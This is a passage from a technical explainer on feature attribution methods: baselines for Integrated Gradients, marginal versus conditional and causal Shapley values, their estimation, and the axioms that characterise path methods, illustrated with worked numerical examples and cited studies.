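The edge needs both pixels, but a black baseline turns their joint effect into a main effect of the bright pixel.

The problem is milder for nearly black pixels, which get noticeable credit only if their slopes are very large. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) shows photographs with altered brightness or saturation in which IG with a black baseline misses the dark hull of a boat and the top of a boot. Other baselines have different problems. IG with a blurred baseline highlighted little in photographs that were already blurred, and IG with a noisy baseline gave neighbouring pixels of the same object very different scores.

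The same property can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets zero attribution, and the attributions cover only what the applicant could change, such as finishing high school. Any interaction between age and education becomes part of the main effect of education. The zero for age is due to the baseline, so it isn't evidence that the model ignores age.

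### What does each common baseline ask?

| Baseline | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black input | Why this output and not the output for no signal? | Zero may be a meaningful value |
| Blurred copy of the input | What does the fine detail add? | Broad shapes remain in the baseline |
| Mean input | How does this case differ from an average one? | The average case may not exist |
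| Chosen contrast case | Why this output and not the output for that case? | The answer applies only to that contrast |
| Many inputs drawn from data | Why this output and not the average output? | The answer depends on the data used |

Zero is a poor stand-in for absence in many tabular datasets. A blood pressure of zero, for example, is an extreme value rather than a missing measurement. The mean avoids such extremes, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that in systems with many variables the mean may be a state that never occurs. The study used the mean as the baseline to explain a model of Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, and found that all three had little importance near the centre of the system's trajectories. If those states are close to the mean, small attributions are expected there and do not necessarily show that the model is insensitive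 to the variables.

The ranking of fixed baselines also varies with the data. Ren and colleagues covered parts of images and measured how much interaction remained or newly appeared, relative to the original image, so a lower score is better. On 20 handwritten digits, the mean-value baseline scored 0.30 and the zero baseline 1.17, but on 20 small colour photographs the mean-value baseline scored 0.80 and the zero baseline 0.66.

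Changing the baseline can matter more than changing the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports tests on 500 ImageNet photographs, scored by the difference between the insertion and deletion scores. IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with a mean baseline and 0.304 with a blurred one. Guided IG scored 0.254 with a black baseline, lower than ordinary IG with a blurred one. Part of the gain may come from the test itself, as with Blur IG.

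A contrast case is a suitable baseline for a question about two specific outcomes. If a lender refused one application and accepted another, the accepted application can be the baseline, and the attributions divide the difference between the two scores. If both applications have the same income, income gets an attribution of zero.

### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of choosing one baseline, a user can draw many from a distribution D and average the attributions:

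aᵢ = average over x' from D of aᵢ(x, x')

Attributions averaged over baselines x' drawn from a distribution D add up to f(x) minus the average of f(x') over D. Averaging IG this way, with baselines from the training data, gives expected gradients. Averaging Baseline Shapley gives random-baseline Shapley, which fills in all the absent features from one randomly drawn input. It draws that input from all of D, whereas a conditional expectation would use only inputs that match the present features.

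Averaging over baselines reduces the black-pixel problem. In the edge example, drawing the black and white baselines equally often gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5. But the problem can return when attributions from different baselines cancel. In a linear model, the average attribution of a feature with weight w is w times the feature's distance from its mean, so a feature at its mean gets zero however large its weight is. Averaging here gives the same result as using the mean input as a single baseline.

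Averaging over baselines does not determine how to divide an interaction. In the running example, drawing the baselines (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) equally often gives an average total of 6. Baseline Shapley and IG still rank x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders, with averages of 3.13 for x₁ and 2.88 for x₂ under Baseline Shapley, and 2.75 and 3.25 under IG.

The amount of interaction depends on how features vary together in D. Sundararajan and Najmi compare two distributions for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). In one, the baseline is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. In the other, each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each feature has a mean of 0.5 in both, but the totals to explain are 0.5 and 0.75. Applying the product formula to each possible baseline shows where the difference lies:

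| Distribution of baselines | Average main effects | Average interaction | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| All four corners equally likely | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Shuffling each column of a dataset separately changes both the total to be attributed and how much of it is interaction, even though every column keeps the same values.

Software can set the baseline without the user noticing. SHAP programs fill in absent features from a background dataset, which users often shrink to save time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a random sample of rows approximates the result for the full data, but replacing the rows with a few cluster centres changes the reference distribution. More computation removes the sampling error but not the effect of using cluster centres.

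*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues against weighting all baselines equally, because uninformative ones dilute the signal. It gives more weight to baselines that score well for the particular input. The drawback is that the reference then differs between inputs, so attributions for two images no longer measure changes from a common starting point.

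*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) earlier proposed taking baselines from coalitions. The method runs IG from inputs in which some features already have their explained values, then averages the results. With two features, half of the baselines are the default input, a quarter have only x₁ at its explained value, and a quarter only x₂. In the running example, x₁ gets 3.17 and x₂ gets 3.08, which sum to 6.25. The method aims to match only the relative sizes of Shapley values, but its ratio of x₁ to x₂ is 1.03, compared with 1.33 for Baseline Shapley. In small simulated mazes, its rankings were closer to the Shapley ranking than those from zero, mean or random baselines. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels it ranked highest affected the classifier about as much as removing those chosen with a zero or mean baseline.

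### Can a baseline be neutral?

In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) derives the reference by asking why the model predicts f(x) rather than f₀, the neutral prediction one would make with no information about the case. For a numerical outcome, f₀ is the average outcome. For a classifier, it comes from the overall class frequencies.

At minimum, the model's average output over the reference distribution must equal f₀. Otherwise, the attributions add up to the wrong total. Hentschel also requires every input in the reference to have the output f₀, and asks for realistic inputs, weighted by how common they are in the data. In practice, the method gives observed inputs more weight the closer their predictions are to f₀, adjusts the weights until the average prediction is exactly f₀, and then averages IG over these inputs.

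Neutrality alone does not determine how much interaction there is. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), suppose f₀ is 0.25. Every baseline with b₁b₂ = 0.25 is neutral, and each gives a total of 0.75:

| Neutral baseline | Interaction term | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1) | 0 | 0.75, 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| (1, 0.25) | 0 | 0, 0.75 |

The weights on these baselines depend on the data, so one person can receive different explanations with data from two populations, even if the model and the average outcome are the same.

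The method also violates linearity, because the set of neutral inputs depends on the model. Hentschel's test function, (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, shows this even though it contains no interaction. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Over many explained inputs, the attributions average 0.44 for x₁ and −0.44 for x₂. Explaining (x₁ − 1)² and x₂ as separate models, each with its own neutral reference, would make both averages 0. Expected gradients uses the same reference for all models, and both of its averages are 0.

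On real data, the choice affected overall feature importance less than attributions for single predictions. In a classifier of handwritten digits, pixel importance averaged over 540 images had a correlation of 0.99 between Hentschel's method and expected gradients, but the most important pixel was the same in only 55% of images. The correlation between Hentschel's method and IG with a black baseline was about 0.75. In a model of house prices, the most important feature differed in 17 to 20% of cases between Hentschel's method and either expected gradients or a mean baseline.

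In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, Hentschel rejects the original advice for IG that the baseline should have an output near zero, because some outputs have no natural zero, such as the position of the box that an object detector draws around an object. Hentschel allows any input as the baseline, provided that the attributions are read as explaining the difference from that input. This is consistent with completeness, which holds for every baseline. Hentschel also accepts other references for other questions, such as the set of accepted applications for someone who was refused.

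Choi and colleagues look for a baseline close to the image being explained. They first adjust the model slightly so that it becomes less confident about the image. They then search within a fixed distance of the image for a baseline to which the original model responds as the adjusted model does to the image. They say this removes every assumption except the model's own biases, but the user still sets the size of the adjustment and the distance.

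*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the nearest realistic point on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half. In tests on synthetic data, this baseline made all attributions positive, which the paper describes as easier to interpret. In a linear model, this result follows from geometry. Suppose an applicant scores 20 on 3x₁ + x₂ and the boundary is at 10. The nearest boundary point is always 3 lower in x₁ and 1 lower in x₂, so the attributions are 9 and 1. An applicant with (0, 20) therefore gets the same explanation as one with (6, 2), even though the first applicant's x₁ is 0. The attributions describe the shortest way to reverse the decision, not what is unusual about the applicant.

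Ren and colleagues prefer the baseline that explains the model with the fewest sizeable terms. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), however, two baselines tie, since (0, 0) leaves only an interaction and (1, 0) leaves only a main effect of x₂. Their practical version penalises terms that involve few features, so it selects (0, 0). The whole increase is then an interaction, which the sharing rule has to divide between x₁ and x₂.

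## What is a coalition worth when some features are missing?

Baseline Shapley fills in every absent feature from one fixed input. Most other Shapley methods average the model's output over many inputs, and they differ in which inputs they include. In the formulas below, S is the set of present features, R is the set of absent ones, and a capital X is an input drawn at random from the data.

| Coalition value | v(S) | What stands in for the absent features |
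|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, x'_R) | Their baseline values |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | Their values in randomly drawn inputs |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Their values in inputs that match x on S |
| Causal | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | The values they would take if someone set the features in S |
| Retraining | g_S(x_S) | Nothing, because g_S is a new model trained on S alone |

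Random-baseline Shapley uses the marginal value, which equals the conditional value if the features are independent. The "do" in the causal value comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and marks an intervention rather than an observation.

Marginal, conditional and causal values all set v to the average output when no features are present and to f(x) when all of them are. The attributions therefore add up to the same total in all three cases, and they can differ only because of coalitions with some but not all features present.

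The terminology is confusing. Many papers call marginal values "interventional" because computing them means intervening on the model's inputs, though not on the world that produced those inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, but that their KernelSHAP algorithm assumes independent features and so estimates marginal ones. Reported "SHAP values" may therefore be based on either conditional or marginal values.

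### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with two binary features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, each with probability 1/2. The model is f = x₁, and the explained input is (1, 1). The output is 1 for this input and 1/2 on average, so the total to divide between the features is 1/2.

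The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so v(1) = 1 under either definition. The definitions differ on v(2). The marginal value is the average output when x₂ is set to 1 and x₁ is drawn from all the data, which is 1/2. The conditional value is the average output over only the cases where x₂ is 1. In those cases x₁ is also 1, so the average is 1.

The same steps work for the product x₁x₂:

| Model | Coalition value | v(1), v(2) | Main effects | Interaction term | Attributions |
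|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Marginal | 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| x₁ | Conditional | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₁x₂ | Marginal | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₁x₂ | Conditional | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The model f = x₁ contains no interaction, yet its conditional values have an interaction term of −1/2. This term comes from the data, in which either feature alone reveals the output, so adding the other to the coalition does not change its value.

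For the product, marginal and conditional values give the same attributions but interaction terms with opposite signs. Under marginal values, neither feature raises the output without the other, whereas under conditional values the features are substitutes. The product is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two definitions yield different Shapley values whenever features are dependent, because its features are completely dependent and its attributions still agree.

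The conditional rows are identical because the two models agree on the only two inputs that occur, returning 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). The models x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and max(x₁, x₂) return the same outputs on these inputs, so they also receive conditional attributions of 1/4 and 1/4. Marginal values also use the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the models differ.

### Credit for features the model does not use

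In the first example, conditional values give x₂ half of the credit although the model never uses it. The y² example of Sundararajan and Najmi has the same structure. The Shapley value still satisfies dummy as a property of v, because x₂ changes v when it is added first. But dummy fails as a property of the model f, which is the property users care about.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found the failure in a real model. They trained a linear model on ten features from 442 diabetes patients, and the fitting procedure gave seven features a coefficient of zero. Conditional values computed from the training data gave credit to all seven.

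Those values were also fragile. If every measurement in x is unique in the dataset, any single feature matches only one row, so v equals f(x) as soon as one feature is present. The first feature added then gets the whole change, and averaged over all orderings, each of the ten features gets a tenth. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result. Counting nearby rows as matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a row must be to count.

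A feature's attribution can even fall when raising the feature raises the output. Suppose f = 100x + y, with three equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output, but y's attribution drops from about 16.1 at (1, 0) to −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in this dataset, so a low y predicts a high output.

Their example of a failure of linearity depends on changing the list of features. In the y² dataset, they explain y² as a model of y alone, which gives y 22.5, and x as a model of x alone, which gives y 0. When they explain the sum y² + x using both features, y gets half of the total of 26.5, which is 13.25 rather than 22.5. If all three explanations include both features, however, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Linearity holds for a fixed list of features because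 the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations. In practice, the danger is with ensembles of decision trees, because someone who explains each tree using only the features in that tree can't simply add up the results.

Correlation short of perfect equality has a milder effect. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, explain the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal values give 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₃ to ρ. The conditional main effects are then 2 + 3ρ and 3 + 2ρ, the interaction term is −5ρ, and equal sharing gives

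x₂: 2 + ρ/2  x₃: 3 − ρ/2

As ρ approaches 1, both attributions approach 2.5. Every path and sharing rule gave the same attributions for an additive model earlier, but the model now has an interaction term that different sharing rules would divide differently.

Conditional attributions also depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the explanation, it received credit and the other features received less.

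Kumar and colleagues analyse the extreme case, an exact copy of a feature. Suppose A and B are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is their product AB. At (1, 1), A and B get 3/8 each. If C, a copy of B, is added as a third feature, conditional values give 5/12 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. B and C together get 1/3, less than B got alone, and A now ranks first instead of tying with B, although the model hasn't changed. Marginal values give C zero and leave A and B at 3/8 each.

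### Should the model see inputs that never occur?

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. Changing one number leaves the others unchanged, however closely related the features are in real life. They argue that the program's inputs cause its output, so an explanation of the program should follow that causation. If we fix the inputs in S and let the rest vary as they usually do, the expected output is exactly the marginal value.

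Computing a marginal value can require running the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with features x₁ and x₂ and an engineered feature x₃ = x₁x₂. To compute the marginal value of {1, 2}, we have to run the model with values of x₃ that don't equal x₁x₂. Training never constrained the model's output on such inputs, yet that output enters the explanation. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair.

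Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional values in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want v(S) to be the best guess at f(x) given only the features in S. Under squared error, the best guess is the conditional expectation.

Both groups ran simulations, but these can't settle the dispute because each measures how well a method reproduces a definition the experimenters had already chosen. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct attribution to be each feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the marginal value. Aas and colleagues took exact conditional Shapley values as the truth. In their tests with normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did worse than all of their conditional estimators once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

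Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) ran a more informative test in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They generated data with 20 features and a hidden bit. In 99% of the cases, every feature is a noisy reading of that bit. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features reflect the opposite bit. A tree-based outlier detector classified all the data correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should rank the first five features highest.

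Marginal values failed to do so for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values fill in missing features from another row, which puts readings of 0 and 1 side by side, and the detector correctly flags the mixture as an outlier. The ground truth did not come from either definition, but an outlier detector is the least favourable case for marginal values because it responds to the patterns that mixing rows destroys.

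The dispute matters most for audits of discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict high incomes, then adjusted it to depend less on the sex column. The original and adjusted networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal value of sex, averaged over people, fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. They conclude that marginal values can hide bias. Sundararajan and Najmi worry instead that conditional values may make a model look biased with respect to a feature when it is not.

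In the equal-features example, let x₁ be sex and x₂ a perfect proxy for it. If a developer replaces f = x₁ with f = x₂, every real person's prediction stays the same. The marginal attribution of sex drops from 1/2 to 0 because the new model doesn't use that column, so an auditor who wants to know whether the proxy replaced it needs the marginal values. The conditional attribution stays at 1/4 because sex still carries information about the prediction. An auditor who wants to know whether outcomes still track sex needs the conditional values, though a high value does not by itself show that anyone has been wronged.

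Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction in their title, and argue that the choice depends on the application. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because when a model's log-odds are linear, setting a feature to its mean changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal attribution, so no other ranking can lower them faster.

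The second application was finding genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. The data combined real measurements of 1,000 genes with a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also credited genes that the model had dropped. Another remedy is to use marginal values with an Elastic Net, a regression that keeps correlated features together and so spreads the credit among them.

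Retraining relies on the data even more. It fits a separate model g_S for every coalition and uses that model's output, or its accuracy, as v(S). If f and each g_S predict the label as well as any model could from the features they use, retraining and conditional values are the same, because both give the probability of the label given the features in S. Frye and colleagues tested this on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of ten features. The gains in accuracy closely matched the conditional values of a single forest. If f is a poor model, the two kinds of value disagree, because f's mistakes affect its conditional values but not the retrained models.

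Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are not a general solution to measuring importance. The examples support a narrower conclusion, that the two kinds of value measure different things and a user who has not decided which to measure cannot interpret either number.

### Interventions in the world

Conditional values treat all dependence alike, whether one feature causes the other or a third factor causes both. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the causal value from the first table. Unlike Janzing and colleagues, Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so setting one feature also changes any features it causes.

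In the equal-features example, the attributions then depend on the direction of causation. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 makes x₂ equal to 1, but setting x₂ leaves x₁ at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Working through the coalitions for each causal structure gives:

| Causal structure | f = x₁: attributions | Interaction term | f = x₁x₂: attributions | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 0 |
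| x₂ causes x₁ | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/2 | 0, 1/2 | 0 |
| A third factor causes both | 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the two features share a common cause, setting one doesn't affect the other, so the causal values equal the marginal ones. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 also makes x₂ equal 1 and produces the whole increase in the product, so the interaction disappears. Causal values can also involve unrealistic inputs. Setting x₂ to 1 while its cause x₁ is 0 produces the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data.

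Heskes and colleagues illustrate the method with bike rentals. Season affects temperature, which affects rentals, and the model uses only temperature. Suppose the average temperature is 10 degrees over the year, 4 in winter and 14 in autumn, and the model adds 50 rentals per degree. It predicts 150 more rentals than average for a 13-degree day, whether the day is in winter or autumn.

| Day | Marginal: season, temperature | Causal: season, temperature |
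|---|---|---|
| Winter, 13 degrees | 0, 150 | −150, 300 |
| Autumn, 13 degrees | 0, 150 | 100, 50 |

Under causal values, the winter day has many rentals for the season because it is unusually warm, while the autumn day is slightly cool. In the first row, setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature by 6 degrees and the expected rentals by 300. Season therefore gets −300 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages −150.

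The credit for season is entirely indirect. Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from giving the model the feature's value while the absent features keep their distribution, and the indirect effect comes from the resulting change in that distribution. Marginal values contain only direct effects. Causal values include indirect effects, so they can also credit a feature the model ignores, which violates the dummy axiom as applied to the model, but only if that feature influences something the model uses.

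In this chain, conditional and causal values would be equal. They differ if we reverse the roles. In a model of hotel occupancy that uses only the season, temperature gets a nonzero conditional value because a warm day is evidence of summer. Its causal value is zero because heating the air would not change the season.

Asymmetric Shapley values also use causal knowledge, by restricting the order in which features arrive. Heskes and colleagues argue that changing the coalition value is enough and that restricting the order has a drawback. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, the total attribution for an output of 1 is 1/2, and each feature gets 1/4. If someone assumes a causal link from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero, asymmetric Shapley values give 0 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂, while causal Shapley values with equal sharing still give 1/4 to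 each.

### Estimating the values

Marginal values need only the model and a sample of data. Conditional values also need the distribution of the absent features for every coalition.

Aas and colleagues developed several estimators. The simplest assumes that the features are jointly normal and uses a standard formula for each conditional distribution. Another makes no such assumption and weights each row of the training data by its closeness to x on the features in S. A parameter called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A very large bandwidth weights every row equally and gives the marginal value that KernelSHAP computes, while a very small one counts only exact matches and gives the equal attributions of the diabetes example. Intermediate bandwidths lie between these two different explanations. The weighting worked well when S had few features but less well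 when it had many, so Aas and colleagues also combined it with the normal distribution.

The conditional expectation is the best prediction of f(x) from the features in S, so one can also estimate it by fitting a second model to predict f(x) from those features, which is a regression problem. Training a separate model for each coalition is accurate but slow, while a single model for all coalitions is easier to scale but usually less accurate.

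*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) removes the training step by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and a new case as input and predicts the answer directly, so it can handle each coalition without retraining.

They first tested it on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could compute the true conditional values. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method. Methods that assume a normal distribution did better still, but the simulated data fit that assumption.

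On real data, where the true value of v(S) is unknown, the evaluation score was the squared difference between f(x) and the estimate of v(S), averaged over coalitions and test cases. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Assuming independence | Best method without TabPFN | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, 8 features | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
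| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

On the abalone data, which has eight features, TabPFN took about 4 minutes on a GPU, while the previous best method took about 12 hours on a CPU. On a fifth dataset, of census records, TabPFN came close to the best method's results in three days, while the best method took 35.

Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it does not win, but on the wine data its score is 80% higher than the best one (lower is better). The model being explained there is a random forest, whose output jumps, and a second random forest reproduces those jumps better than TabPFN does. In the first column, assuming independence gives a score about eight times as high on the abalone data, because the measurements are highly correlated. The conditional expectation minimises this score by definition,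 so the result shows that marginal values are poor estimates of conditional ones but gives no reason to prefer either.

Causal values require more than data. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user also knows the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the paper's example, age affects education, and education affects seniority at work. Learning that someone has a degree changes a guess about their age, but awarding them the degree does not change their age.

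Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values, but their method needed a separate statistical formula for each coalition, and often separate models to estimate that formula's parts. Parafita and colleagues train one model of the whole graph and use it to generate each feature from its causes and random noise. To estimate any v(S), they fix the features in S, generate the others with the model and average the output. In 30 repetitions on synthetic data with known answers, causal models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate attributions, and a simple linear model did poorly. Marginal attributions were far from the causal ones.

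They also avoid redundant work. If A affects the output only through B, then fixing A makes no difference once B is fixed, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). In random graphs with arrows between a tenth of the possible pairs, this left only about 10% of the coalitions to compute as the graphs grew. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, the running time fell less, from 26 minutes to 21. The work isn't reduced if the model takes every listed feature as a direct input, which is common when explaining a model.

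The method's weakness is still its dependence on a correct causal graph. It requires every combination of feature values to be possible, which rules out features that are exactly equal, but features that are almost always equal raise the same difficulty. All three causal structures in the earlier table can produce the same data, and reversing the arrow moves nearly all the credit for x₁x₂ from one feature to the other. The synthetic tests supplied the correct graph, so their accuracy figures do not include errors caused by a wrong one.

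## Do the axioms single out one method?

IG and the Shapley value each have a uniqueness theorem, which users often cite as a reason to prefer that method. The theorems do not contradict each other, because they start from different axioms and apply to different objects.

By Shapley's theorem, once every coalition has a value, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. The theorem does not specify how to assign those values, and it does not cover methods such as IG, which also use the model's output between the corners of the box. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy these four axioms for continuous features.

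They also correct a stronger claim by Lundberg and Lee, who replaced linearity with a consistency axiom and concluded that symmetry was then unnecessary. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if its contribution to every coalition stays the same or increases. Adding the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in output satisfies consistency and the other remaining axioms, but the attributions can differ from the Shapley values.

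### The first proof for IG and its gaps

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG in two steps. They first stated that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (two networks with identical outputs must get identical attributions), and then that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including Baseline Shapley, satisfy the same axioms, so even the original claim covered only single-path methods. One reason for wanting a single path was to limit computation, since IG needs only 20 to 300 gradient calls.

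The second step fails because symmetry constrains a path only when two features share both their baseline value and their explained value. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, proved that two such features must move together, and that otherwise the path is free to bend. Their own example of a bent path can move a feature backwards. From (0, 0) to (3, 1), it first takes x₂ below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a cleaner one for features between 0 and 1:

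γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²)

From (0, 0) to (1, 1), both exponents are 1 and the path is straight. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), the second exponent is 0.25, so x₂ increases early in the path. For the product x₁x₂, this path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, while IG gives 0.25 to each. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight-line path.

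They also found a gap in the proof of completeness. The proof assumed only that the output is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase, a function of one variable, meets both conditions, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. Its slopes therefore integrate to 0, even though the function rises from 0 to 1. The proof works if the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the input change, as in common networks, and if the slopes exist almost everywhere along the path.

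The first step also failed. It relied on a cost-sharing theorem by Eric Friedman, in which costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative amount. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, pointed out that neither condition holds for models in general. Without these conditions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For example, a path for x₁x₂ could go once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then raise x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 1. It gives −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, which add up to the correct total of 1, but x₁'s attribution is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output.

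### What the repaired theorem allows

Lundstrom and colleagues ruled out such paths with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their explained values. With this axiom, the first step holds in a corrected form. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state in the 2025 journal version of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The weights in the average may depend on the explained input and the baseline, but not on the model.

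The theorem covers analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point and include networks built from smooth units such as sigmoids. It also covers networks with ReLU or max layers if, for almost every path in the average, only a negligible part of the path's length lies on points where the network is not differentiable. It does not cover models with jumps, such as decision trees.

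The new axiom excludes the earlier rule that gives x₁ half of the term of {x₁, x₂} but all of the term of {x₁, x₂, x₃}. The function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃ never falls as the features go from 0 to 1, but under this rule x₁ gets 1/2 from the first term, nothing from the second and −1 from the third, for a total of −1/2.

But the four axioms allow a wide range of attributions. In the running example, 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ can receive anything between 2 and 6, with the rest of the total of 7 going to x₂. IG, Baseline Shapley, both edge paths and the staircases between them all satisfy the axioms. Guided IG does not, because its path depends on the model, and conditional values do not, because they can credit a feature that the model ignores.

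Two more axioms, symmetry and affine scale invariance, together select the straight line among single monotone paths. Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes, as when a temperature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match. If every feature changes between the baseline and the input, rescaling can make them all run from 0 to 1. All features then share the same two values, so symmetry forces them to move together along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line between the original points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had first tried a stronger form of symmetry instead, in which swapping two features' values also swaps their attributions, but a method could still satisfy it by using a path with corners for one input and the mirror image of that path for the swapped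 input.

This argument does not apply to averages of methods. The equal average of IG and Baseline Shapley satisfies all six axioms and gives attributions of 3.67 and 3.33 in the running example.

### Axioms that lead to IG

Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose a bank pays a bonus of 1 for every unit by which the sum of two deposits exceeds 12. Deposits of 15 and 5 earn a bonus of 8. Proportionality requires attributions of 6 and 2, which IG gives, while Baseline Shapley gives 5.5 and 2.5.

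Few models depend only on a sum, but linearity and affine scale invariance carry the axiom much further. The interaction in the running example shows how, using the identity

6x₁x₂² = (x₁ + 2x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ + x₁³ − 6x₂³

At (1, 1), the first cube equals 27. If we treat 2x₂ as a single feature, the cube depends only on the sum of two features with values 1 and 2, so proportionality gives 9 to x₁ and 18 to x₂. The second piece equals −16 and gives −8 to each. The last two pieces use one feature each and give 1 to x₁ and −6 to x₂. In total, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 4, the same one-third and two-thirds split that IG gives.

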